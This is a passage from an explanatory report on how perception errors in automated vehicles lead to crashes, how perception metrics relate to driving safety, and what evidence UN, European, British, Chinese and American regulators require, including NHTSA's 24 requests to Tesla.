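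The results don't show that 99% of perception failures are harmless, because the researchers continued only selected scenes beyond five seconds, and five seconds is often too short for an error to cause a crash. They chose scenes with many errors close to the car's path, so they probably found most of the worst cases, but nobody knows how the other scenes would have ended.

Adding a camera to lidar clearly increased the share of obstacles that Apollo detected, but it increased the share of Apollo's detections that were real objects even more. Apollo still misses an object if neither sensor's model recognises it. In one scene, Apollo failed to detect a deer throughout a turn and hit the animal. It did not collide when the researchers replaced the deer with a pedestrian of ordinary height.

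How much perception error a car can tolerate depends on the distance its planner leaves around obstacles. If the planned path passes two metres from a pedestrian, a half-metre error in her position does no harm, but the same error can cause a collision if the path passes within 40 centimetres. Apollo sometimes planned paths so close to pedestrians that a slight wobble in a turn was dangerous even when the system had detected them. Wider margins would help, but a car that always kept two metres from obstacles would get stuck on a narrow street.

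### Errors chosen to make a planner crash

Random errors rarely happen at the worst moment, so Sadeghi and colleagues searched for errors that do. They altered the list of detected objects rather than the camera and lidar data, removing vehicles from some frames and shifting or rotating them in others. They wanted to find the list with the highest perception score that still made the planner crash the car.

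The program starts its search by hiding one vehicle for a whole simulated drive. If that causes a collision, it gradually shortens the time the vehicle is hidden to roughly the minimum that still causes one. It then restores some of the missing detections, adds small position errors, and keeps each change that improves the perception score without preventing the collision.

The researchers tried this on two planners in five driving situations. In a left turn across traffic, the search needed only one missed detection, alongside 389 correct ones with an average position error of six centimetres. The rest of the effect came from the timing of the errors, which were concentrated when the cars were close together. In some cases, a series of small shifts in the same direction caused tracking errors. Disrupting a planner that was following a car in a single lane took at least 63 missed detections,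 perhaps because the planner only had to adjust its speed.

In most of these failures, perception scored above the 99th percentile of results from BEVFusion, a leading detector, on real recordings, so a developer looking only at the scores would have judged perception unusually good just before the crash.

It is much less clear how often such errors would happen by chance. In every situation, the planners had avoided crashing when tested with 100 random samples of BEVFusion's typical errors. When the researchers added random changes to the harmful errors, most of the crashes soon disappeared while the perception scores stayed high. This suggests that each failure depends on a narrow combination of errors. There could still be many such combinations, and Sadeghi and colleagues say that they cannot calculate the total probability of these combinations. The other vehicles also followed fixed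 paths, so none braked to avoid the car.

The method is more useful for fixing planners than for estimating crash rates. If a single missed detection can cause a collision, the planner relies too heavily on the latest frame, and engineers can correct that without knowing how often such misses occur.

### Position errors on a test track

Galloway's Virginia Tech thesis, *Assessing Effects of Object Detection Performance on Simulated Crash Outcomes* (2023), started from perception errors measured on a real car. The car was a Lincoln fitted with a commercial perception system, seven cameras and eight radars. It stood still while another car acted out five common intersection conflicts, three times each. Satellite positioning accurate to about ten centimetres gave the other car's true path.

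The median position error along the worse axis was between about half a metre and two metres when the other car was in front, and 4.6 metres, nearly a car's length, when it crossed from the side. Position errors also varied more when the system failed to combine its radar and camera data.

Galloway then simulated 2,100 attempts to avoid a crash, half with perfect perception and half with the other car shifted by the measured errors. The share of attempts that ended in a collision and the impact speed barely changed. But the predicted risk of serious injury in the automated car changed by up to 6.2 percentage points, because a small shift can turn a full frontal impact into a glancing one.

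The shifted position represents where the car predicts the other vehicle will be, so the 6.2 points are an error in the car's forecast, not extra injuries. Such an error would matter for a planner that chooses between braking and swerving by comparing likely injuries. In some cases the measured errors made a crash look less severe than it would have been.

The simulation could not show the effect of late detection, because the car began to brake or steer at the same distance with either kind of perception. That distance was also too short to avoid the crash by braking alone. So the small change in collisions is weak evidence about missed or delayed detections, the errors behind several of Apollo's crashes.

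### Altered signs and commercial cars

Researchers usually test adversarial stickers on open models, and the results may not carry over to cars on sale. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 that recognise stop signs, speed limit signs or both. They used three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector. Because the cars' software is secret, they optimised the stickers against two public detectors and hoped the same patterns would fool the cars.

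This gave 30 combinations of method, public detector, car and sign, and the researchers tried each one three times. The car recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations and missed it every time in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car model. The methods' overall success rate was 6.7%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for patterns made using one research model and tested on another.

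Part of the explanation may be that cars keep signs in memory after they go out of view. Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four car models still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps an object for at most three seconds after it goes out of view.

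Memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If a sticker hides the sign with probability *p* at each of *n* independent moments, it hides the sign at all of them with probability *p*ⁿ. A sticker that works 90% of the time would hide the sign at all ten of ten such moments only 35% of the time. Memory makes it easier to fake a sign, because one detection is enough. An image that fools the car only 10% of the time would succeed at least once in ten moments with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Consecutive frames are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell to 6.6% or less, from about 50% to 90% against research models.

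However, memory does not explain the pattern across the four cars, because the one model without memory resisted every attack and the only model the stickers fooled had it. The stickers may have failed mostly because the cars' detectors differ too much from the public ones. An attacker with access to a car's own software might do better.

The tests took place in sunshine at 5 mph, the speed limit of the rooftop car park. At that speed a car has about 22 seconds to detect a sign over the last 50 metres, compared with less than four at 30 mph. The researchers also judged success by what the car displayed to the driver, not by whether it stopped. Storing an object's location works only if the object stays still, so a car that can no longer detect a walking pedestrian needs to predict where she has gone.

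### Metrics that weight errors by their effect on driving

If a missed pedestrian at ten metres matters more than one at 100, a perception score should reflect that. Kaul and colleagues' braking-based scores are one way to do it. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, instead give each object a weight equal to its criticality multiplied by the severity of a possible collision. For vehicles, criticality depends mainly on the time to collision, *t*, in seconds:

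*C* = 1 / (1 + e^(3(*t* − 2.5)))

A vehicle one second from a collision gets a criticality of 0.99, and one four seconds away gets 0.01. A pedestrian within about five or six metres always gets 1, because people can change direction suddenly. Severity comes from statistical models of real crashes, which account for speed and, for pedestrians, age. The score counts the worst error 16 times and the second worst four times, so that many easy detections cannot hide one dangerous miss.

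Another approach is to score detections by how much their errors change the planned path. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) runs the planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then measures how far apart the two plans are. Missing a pedestrian in the lane therefore counts far more than missing a parked car behind a fence, which doesn't change the plan. People who compared detection errors agreed with this metric more often than with the usual ones. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, applied the metric to every entry in a public detection contest and found that it was only somewhat correlated with average precision.

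A sensible alternative to the standard metric may not predict crashes any better. Schreier and colleagues tested this with 16 lidar detectors. They ran each one in the same simulated car on 36 routes and compared its detection scores with its collisions and its overall driving score, which combines route progress with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The table gives the strength of each correlation, where 1 is a perfect linear relation.

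| Detection metric | With driving score | With collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| nuScenes score (adds errors in position, size, heading and speed) | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The two planner-based metrics did worse than ordinary average precision. They may penalise harmless changes, such as a path that shifts half a metre on an empty road, as heavily as dangerous ones. Schreier and colleagues did not test the exact formula from the 2020 paper, and a different planner might give different results. A much simpler change, weighting average precision by how close each object was, raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955, the highest in the study. It also lowered the correlation with the driving score, because it favoured cautious cars that made less progress.

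These correlations are much higher than those from the real street. Schreier and colleagues calculated the detection scores from the same drives that produced the collisions, and averaged over 36 routes. They had also stopped training half of their detectors early, which widened the range of quality and made the detectors easier to rank. Lambertenghi and colleagues had to predict a single later run from a separate recording, which is closer to what a developer must do before a road test. Offline scores are still worth calculating because they took about four minutes per detector, while the simulated driving took three days.

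Researchers face a similar problem when they score planned paths instead of detections. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for planners tested both on recordings and in simulation. The distance between a planned path and the one a human drove did not predict the planner's driving score in simulation. A combined score for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort did predict it, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. The correlation was 0.83 for the progress component alone, but only 0.45 for the collision component.

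All eight planners avoided at-fault collisions in 97.8% to 99.5% of recorded scenes, so their scores on that component differed little. The simulated driving score also penalises slow driving. The planner with the best collision record was third on the combined score but only fifth in simulation, apparently because it drove too cautiously. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 versions of one end-to-end model and found that better collision scores on recordings went with worse driving in simulation. It suggests that this is because vehicles in a recording cannot react to the car. A developer who wants to know whether a car will hit people should therefore check any offline metric against collisions, because a metric can predict the overall driving score mainly by rewarding progress.

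## Evidence required for approval under United Nations, European, British and Chinese rules

Regulators who approve cars before sale must decide how much weight to give simulated crashes, detection scores and test drives. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (ADS). The rules require a manufacturer to present a safety case and support it with audits, tests and reports from cars in service.

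### Two instruments with different legal force

The forum adopted two instruments with shared technical content because its members belong to different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how they differ. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle model before anyone can sell it. The regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether to write it into its own law.

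Twelve parties voted for the GTR, including the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is then expected to start adding all or part of a GTR to its national rules. A party that cannot do so must explain why to the forum in writing.

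Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on 30 July, and it takes effect unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* wrongly gives the date as "roughly one month" after the vote. No authority has yet approved or rejected a car under the regulation, so how strict it will be in practice is unknown.

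Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's approvals, so it matters which authority grants them. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also apply to authorities that accept an approval from abroad. The British representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval, GlobalAutoRegs reports. A country may therefore have to rely on a foreign authority's judgement of whether a car detects pedestrians well enough.

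Both instruments cover systems at Level 3 and above. They exclude driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised), so they would not cover the crashes in glare and fog that NHTSA is investigating.

### What a manufacturer must show

The central requirement in the January 2026 draft of the GTR is that an ADS must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" (quoted in Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2026, a trade group for the American car industry). Section 4.1.2.1 adds that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". A manufacturer needs five kinds of evidence to show that a system meets such requirements.

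| Evidence | What the manufacturer provides | What it can reveal about perception |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Procedures for managing risk over the system's whole life, which an outsider audits | Whether someone is responsible for tracking and fixing known faults |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence for a particular ADS feature | Why the manufacturer thinks detection is good enough |
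| Tests | Results from simulation, a test track and real roads | Failures in conditions that the testers chose |
| Monitoring and reporting | Prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on serious ones, and periodic reports on trends | Failures that the tests missed |
| Data recording | Stored data about safety-relevant events | What was in front of the car before a crash |

Amendments from June 2026 require images to be recorded from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the Uber crash in Tempe, the software first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so a recording of this length would have covered the time from detection to impact. The images would not show how the software classified what the cameras captured. To find out why a car failed to brake, investigators would also need the software's logs, or would have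 to run the same software version on the recorded data.

### Coverage of driving conditions

The rules put great weight on coverage, or how completely the tests represent the conditions in which the car will drive. The provisions quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* require a manufacturer to explain how it finds and selects scenarios, which must include nominal, critical and failure situations. In Foretellix's summary, a nominal situation is ordinary driving, a critical one requires prompt action to avoid or soften a crash, and a failure situation involves a fault such as a dead sensor. By these definitions, a working camera's failure to detect a pedestrian in low sun has to be caught in the nominal or critical tests, because no part has broken.

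Paragraph 7.3.2.16(a) of Regulation No. 185 requires the safety case to set out the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", where ODD means operational design domain. Under paragraph 8.3.2.1.2, the assessor checks whether "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" (simulation, track tests and road tests) is enough to support the manufacturer's claims. A manufacturer that cannot simulate fog well could therefore use tests in real fog instead. Under paragraph 8.3.1.4(g), the evidence must provide "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events", including conditions at and beyond the limits of the design domain.

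The provisions mean that a mileage total is not enough by itself, but road testing is still one of the three pillars. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, therefore goes too far when it concludes that miles driven do not count as evidence under the regulation.

The manufacturer chooses both the coverage metric and the target, and a coarse metric makes the target easy to meet. For example, DeepScenario's crashes would score 100% on a metric that checked only whether each of its weather, lighting and collision types appeared, although its rain and darkness had little effect on the car.

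A finer metric requires far more tests. Suppose a manufacturer divides pedestrian encounters by four kinds of weather, three of lighting, five distances and six of clothing, giving 360 combinations. One successful test of each would complete the list but give very little evidence of how often detection fails. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% in every combination, the manufacturer would need about 300 tests of each without a failure, or 108,000 in total. Only simulation can realistically provide that many, so the manufacturer's case would depend heavily on the simulator's credibility.

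### Judging whether a simulation is credible

A simulation toolchain is the set of programs that produces a virtual test, including the models of the sensors, the car and the traffic. Paragraph 5.2.1.8.1, which the June 2026 amendments added to the GTR, requires manufacturers to document the scope of each toolchain and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For example, a manufacturer might document that its toolchain is suitable for testing how the planner responds to a list of objects, but not how a camera detects people in fog. An assessor could then reject any simulated fog result in the safety case.

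The EU had already set criteria for virtual tests in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, its rules for fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, the regulation divides credibility into five properties, which the table applies to a simulated pedestrian in fog.

| Property | What the assessor asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the toolchain simulate, and what are the risks of relying on it? | It can simulate fog for cameras but not for lidar |
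| Accuracy | How closely does it reproduce real data? | The detector picks up the pedestrian at about the same distance in simulated and real fog |
| Correctness | Are the data and algorithms sound? | The fog model contains no coding errors and behaves sensibly at every density |
| Usability | Do its users have the right training and procedures? | Engineers know which fog settings they can rely on |
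| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit the system and its design domain? | Nobody uses a toolchain checked only in daylight to support a claim about fog at night |

Accuracy is probably the hardest of these to establish for perception. As the simulated cracks in camera glass showed, an assessor should compare the detector's responses to real and simulated data, as well as the images. Technical guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has an appendix on assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains.

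The Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls the GTR's simulation requirements "extremely prescriptive" because some cover the qualifications of individual staff. It also objects that the draft gives no clear benchmark for how much validation is enough. The second objection is stronger because, without a threshold, one authority might accept a simulator that is wrong in 5% of paired tests while another rejects it. Checking staff qualifications is a reasonable precaution, since an engineer who misuses a good simulator can produce a misleading result.

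Regulators have run into the same problem with other UN vehicle rules. At a May 2026 workshop on virtual tests for those rules, most participants wanted to build on the ADS provisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), they still had to agree on levels of credibility, uncertainties, safety margins and the skills auditors need.

A safety margin would make an imperfect simulator more useful. If paired tests show that a real car reacts up to 0.1 seconds later than its simulated version, an assessor could accept a simulated stop from 30 mph only if the car halted at least 1.3 metres short of the pedestrian. This works for a measured delay, but a margin is harder to set when the simulated person is easier to detect than a real one.

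### Confirmatory tests by the assessor

The assessor can also run its own "confirmatory" tests. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance on choosing them. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the choice depends on the ADS feature, its design domain and the scenarios in the safety case. The tests can take place inside, at the edge of or outside the design domain. A test outside it could show, for instance, whether a car not meant to drive in thick fog detects the fog and stops safely.

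The proposal allows confirmatory tests in simulation, within the limits of what the toolchain can do. This saves time, but an assessor who uses the manufacturer's simulator will reproduce its errors. For example, if simulated pedestrians are easier to detect than real ones, the assessor's tests will also overstate how well the system detects pedestrians. The June amendments clarified that the detailed provisions on track tests apply when such tests are "conducted or required", which suggests that not every approval will include track tests.

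The standards body SAE proposed stronger wording for the guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. One proposal would let an assessor point out scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request more tests. In another, SAE described the purpose of confirmatory testing as verifying that the manufacturer's own testing is accurate.

A small number of tests can realistically check the manufacturer's reported results. Suppose the assessor picks 20 scenarios at random from those that the manufacturer reports as passes. If a tenth of the reported passes are wrong, the assessor has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one. The tests cannot show that the car is safe, because even if it passes all 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). The manufacturer must not know the scenarios in advance, because it could then tune its software to pass them.

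### Learned perception and deliberate attacks

The rules regulate learned perception mainly by its results. An ADS must detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and react properly to priority vehicles, whatever software it uses. If a detector often misses people in fog, the manufacturer must improve it or exclude fog from the design domain. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists a drafting paper that clarifies a statement on the use of artificial intelligence, so the drafters also considered the technology directly.

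However, neither Foretellix's account of the coverage provisions nor GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the GTR mentions a minimum detection score or a test with adversarial examples. Manufacturers must address cybersecurity, and an assessor could use that requirement to ask about altered road signs. But an audit that concentrates on hacking might miss such attacks, because putting a sticker on a stop sign doesn't require access to the car's computers.

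Many Americans would like a more direct check. In a December 2024 survey of 2,130 adults, Consumer Reports (2026) found that 59% strongly supported and 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to ensure that driverless cars detect and respond to people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver would.

The drafters have discussed which objects a car must respond to. In May 2026, an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Other experts noted that an annex already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether a car would have to respond to insects. The drafters agreed to discuss the proposal further in July. The issue has come up in simulation, where Apollo hit a deer that it had failed to detect.

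Specific rules for AI are still in preparation. In October 2026, Japan proposed a review of end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan is concerned that outsiders can see little of how such a system decides, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. Japan wants the working group to identify the issues first, then consider specific requirements and amendments. A separate UN reference document on AI in vehicles is due in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

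In the same month, the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers instead run an "AI management system" covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring on the road. This aims to avoid both AI test procedures for each product and a new approval for each model update. Manufacturers could then fix faults quickly, but updates can also introduce new ones, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with school buses. Under the Dutch approach, the manufacturer would have to catch such a fault in its own tests before release.

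### Learning from failures in service

Manufacturers must monitor their cars after approval and report serious events. It is less clear whether they must also add each failure to the safety case and the test scenarios. Consumer Reports interprets the management system and safety case requirements as a way to keep safety claims valid as the software and design domain change. Manufacturers would find that hard to do while ignoring failures on the road. Foretellix lists feedback from cars in service among the questions that developers now have to answer, but it cites no provision for this, as it does for each of its points about coverage.

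After an incident like the one behind Waymo's flooded-road recall, a manufacturer could report it, install a fix and do nothing more. A specific duty to feed failures back would also require the manufacturer to add flooded roads to its tests, rerun those tests after later updates, and revise any claim in the safety case that the incident had contradicted.

The definitions of reportable events are also in dispute. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that an injury threshold of "medical attention" could include someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy. It also objects to counting every crash after which a vehicle is towed, because minor sensor damage can make a driverless car undrivable. However, a minor collision can still result from a serious perception failure, which is a reason to count such crashes.

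In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on indicators that could warn of danger before a crash. The research used American recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. These results are promising, but neither indicator can register a vehicle that the car never detected, and a count of late detections has the same limitation.

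GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working party on automated vehicles also set up a task force in September on exchanging information about scenarios. If manufacturers shared scenarios from their own failures, each could test its cars on situations that another company's cars had misinterpreted, such as a pickup being towed.

### European, British and Chinese rules

The European regulation is narrower than the UN rules because it applies only to fully automated vehicles, but it is more specific about traffic scenarios. According to a recital on EUR-Lex, it sets parameters for the scenarios that manufacturers and authorities use. It also sets criteria for judging the safety concept and the results of virtual tests, and requires manufacturers to report data from cars in use. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance on type-approval tests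 and the design domain.

The 2022 text also suggests a numerical target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, although manufacturers can justify another measure. At an average speed of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the American average of 1.09. A fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death to demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence from driving alone. No manufacturer can do that before approval, so approval has to rely on tests and argument even when the regulation includes a numerical target.

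The Commission amended these rules on 3 March 2026 through *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation No. 185 to its type-approval system soon after the UN vote. This addition would extend the European framework to Level 3.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles. Tests before release can support a claim that the first aim is met, but the second also requires data from after release. The Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. Their reports could describe perception failures in as much detail as the NTSB's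 report on the Tempe crash. In June 2025, the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain, and it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

British officials are also trying to make the UN rules easier to apply. In October 2026, they and Britain's vehicle approval agency, the VCA, discussed whether authorities could approve an ADS separately from the car. A supplier could then avoid repeating the audit for every model. They warned that the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Perception is another reason for caution, because a camera on a tall van has a different view from one on a low car. The British paper proposes still validating the ADS in the vehicle.

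In January 2026, China's representative told the working party that the regulation China is drawing up builds on the UN's draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions to fit the national system. After the June vote, China said it was willing to implement the GTR. The added detail could make Chinese approval stricter if it sets limits that a car must meet, or simply more predictable if it describes more documents that the manufacturer must submit.

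### Documents or pass/fail tests

OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and suppliers, told the forum that the safety-case approach in the UN rules ensures a high level of safety while leaving room for innovation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the GTR sets no single performance metric.

There are good technical reasons for this. A fixed test of school-bus detection would have missed the Waymo fault, because the cars recognised the bus and then responded badly. Developers can also train their software for a known test without improving how it performs in other situations. A test that suits a taxi in Phoenix may also be irrelevant to a lorry on a German motorway.

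Consumer Reports supports safety cases but warns that without meaningful independent evaluation they could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. It wants objective criteria for comparing the car with a human driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which supported adoption of the GTR, also objects that the human-driver standard cannot be measured as drafted. It adds that rules about a company's internal processes do not set a minimum level of safety, and that third-party review remains subjective. It wants measurable, scenario-based criteria, but wants manufacturers to certify their own vehicles.

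Without a set number for the human benchmark, manufacturers could classify the same collision differently. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let them choose how to define a competent and careful driver, with no method presumed better than another. Suppose one manufacturer assumes a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and another assumes 1.5 seconds. At 30 mph, with braking at 6 m/s², the first manufacturer's driver stops in 25 metres and the second's in 35 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the first manufacturer has to count a collision as avoidable, while the second can call it unavoidable.

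A compulsory set of basic perception tests, used alongside the safety case, would remove some of this freedom. The tests could include pedestrians in fog, glare and darkness, with the exact scenes kept secret beforehand. Passing would not prove that a car is safe, but if a car failed within its own design domain, the manufacturer would have to fix it or narrow the domain, even if the car's documents were persuasive.

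In September 2026, Britain reported that some requirements in UN Regulation No. 185 have no provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. A draft guidance document is meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently, but according to GlobalAutoRegs it adds no new obligations. The working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments, so authorities will probably have to interpret "reasonable coverage" themselves when they judge the first applications.

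## Evidence American regulators ask for

In the United States, no authority approves a car model before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA intervenes later if a vehicle breaks a standard or has a dangerous defect. The American vote for the UN's template rules in June 2026 did not change this. NHTSA therefore asks for most of its evidence about perception after something has gone wrong, or when a company wants an exemption.

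### Self-certification

No federal standard yet tests the perception of an automated driving system (ADS). The closest is Standard 127, which requires automatic emergency braking in light vehicles. NHTSA plans to revise it, according to Sidley. A car needs to detect an obstacle to brake for it, but passing a braking test is weak evidence that a driverless car can recognise a closed ramp or a flooded road.

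The older standards mostly concern the vehicle itself. In a dispute over whether Zoox's driverless taxi met them, neither side's position depended on how well the taxi detected pedestrians. The taxi has no steering wheel or pedals, and Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* reports that the company certified it in 2022. NHTSA objected that the standards required hand and foot controls, windscreen wipers and mirrors. Zoox replied that it had certified the taxi in good faith under a reasonable reading of the rules.

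The same issue has come up with Tesla's Cybercab, which also lacks human controls. Bode (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating Tesla for using the car in Austin without going through the exemption process.

Most driverless taxis on American roads comply with the existing standards and need no exemption, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Their makers can put them on the road without first showing NHTSA any evidence about perception. Whether the agency reviews a driverless car in advance depends largely on features such as pedals and mirrors, even though failing to detect a pedestrian is equally dangerous with or without them.

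### NHTSA's 24 requests to Tesla

NHTSA can demand much more once it suspects a defect. On 2 July 2026, it sent Tesla 24 requests in EA26002, its investigation of FSD crashes in glare, fog and dust, with answers due by 12 August. A company that does not answer fully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million. The table covers all 24 requests.

| Request | Subject | What Tesla has to provide |
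|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vehicles | Every car that has used FSD, with its hardware version |
| 2 | Mileage | Monthly miles since July 2024, by model and driving mode |
| 3 | "Direct photon-counting" | A technical description, test results, and the versions that use it |
| 4 | An internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" | Related messages, test records and safety assessments |
| 5 | "Regressions", a performance metric in Tesla's documents | Its definition, comparisons between versions, and poor-visibility tests from before and after Tesla dropped radar |
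| 6 | Sensors | The role of each in detecting objects and events, from 2020 to 2026 |
| 7 | Recognising poor visibility | Which conditions FSD can and cannot recognise, and how long each step towards a warning takes |
| 8 | Sensor performance | Detection and classification distances, and the accuracy of speed measurements, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
| 9 | Each crash | Software version, alerts, impact speed, logs and video |
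| 10 | Tests and analyses | All work related to the alleged defect, including planned work, with its findings and what prompted it |
| 11 | Software and hardware changes | The reason for each, its expected and actual effect on crashes, and whether Tesla will file a recall |
| 12 | Public statements | Whether 15 statements by Tesla and Elon Musk match what FSD can do |
| 13 | Keeping drivers ready | What triggers each alert, and whether drivers can turn it off |
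| 14 | Changes to alerts | The reasons, and any tests of the effect on drivers |
| 15 | Two versions of the software that detects poor visibility | Training and test data, error counts and thresholds |
| 16 | Reducing false alarms | Each change since April 2023, and any increase in missed detections |
| 17 | Detection logic | How the software recognises and classifies poor visibility |
| 18–19 | What owners know | What Tesla tells them about FSD's limits, and what they understand |
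| 20–21 | Hands and other activities | What Tesla considers acceptable, and how it affects drivers' ability to intervene |
| 22–23 | Attention | How FSD keeps drivers engaged, with and without the monitoring system |
| 24 | Misuse | The kinds Tesla considered, and what it did about them |

#### Tracing one crash

Request 9 would give investigators much of what ordinary crash reports leave out. It covers crashes in poor visibility when FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before the crash. NHTSA asks for the raw video and for images showing the path FSD had planned and the road users around it. If a van appears in the video but not in those images, perception probably failed. If the van appears in both but the planned path runs through it, the fault is more likely to be in prediction or planning.

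Tesla also has to state which software each car was running and whether it included two particular updates. Investigators can then check whether a car already had a fix when it crashed.

Request 7 is about timing. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 mph towards a stopped vehicle hidden by fog, and the fog comes into view six seconds before the car would reach the vehicle. FSD takes three seconds to recognise the fog and another second to warn the driver. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² still hits the vehicle at about 53 mph. If FSD had recognised the fog in one second, the same driver would have stopped with seven metres to spare. A test that recorded only whether a warning appeared would score both cases equally.

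The warning also has to get the driver's attention. According to NHTSA, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. In Request 14, NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and what tests it ran on drivers' ability to recognise that they had to take over.

#### Checking Tesla's tests

Requests 15 and 16 could show whether Tesla accepted more missed detections in return for fewer false alarms. Suppose it tests the visibility software on 10,000 clips, of which 200 show a badly degraded view (these figures are invented):

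| | Degraded views caught | Degraded views missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an update | 190 | 10 | 490 |
| After an update | 150 | 50 | 98 |

Drivers would notice 80% fewer needless warnings and probably think the software had improved, even though it now missed five times as many dangerous views. NHTSA also wants to know how many examples of fog, glare and dust are in the training and test data. If the test set contained only a handful of dusty roads, a good score would be weak evidence that the software works in dust.

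Other requests could show what Tesla knew before the crashes. NHTSA considers "Radar Saves Us" particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras. Related test records could show whether Tesla's own tests had predicted the failures.

In Request 12, NHTSA asks whether each of two advertising claims about Tesla's FSD is consistent with what the system has done in testing or in use. Tesla wrote on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe such claims may supervise the system less closely.

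The requests have gaps. The mileage in request 2 is divided by driving mode but not by weather, so NHTSA still could not calculate a crash rate in fog. The mileage data also start in July 2024, after the fatal crash. Request 9 does not cover near misses. Tesla can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential business information out of the public file. Even so, the letter is a good list of what an investigator needs to link a crash to a perception defect.

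### Exemptions and changeable operating terms

A company whose vehicle does not meet a standard can apply for what is known as a Part 555 exemption. In most cases, this allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. In July 2026, NHTSA published interim guidance on what applicants should submit. For an automated driving system (ADS), the suggestions in NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* include:

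- the operational design domain, and conditions such as fog, snow or dust that may affect performance
- the safety case, with the metrics and thresholds used to decide that the system is safe enough
- the methods of verification and validation, and the results of any outside assessment
- the types and positions of sensors, and the limits of their coverage near the vehicle and far from it
- earlier test mileage, and incidents that caused death, injury or (within five years) property damage
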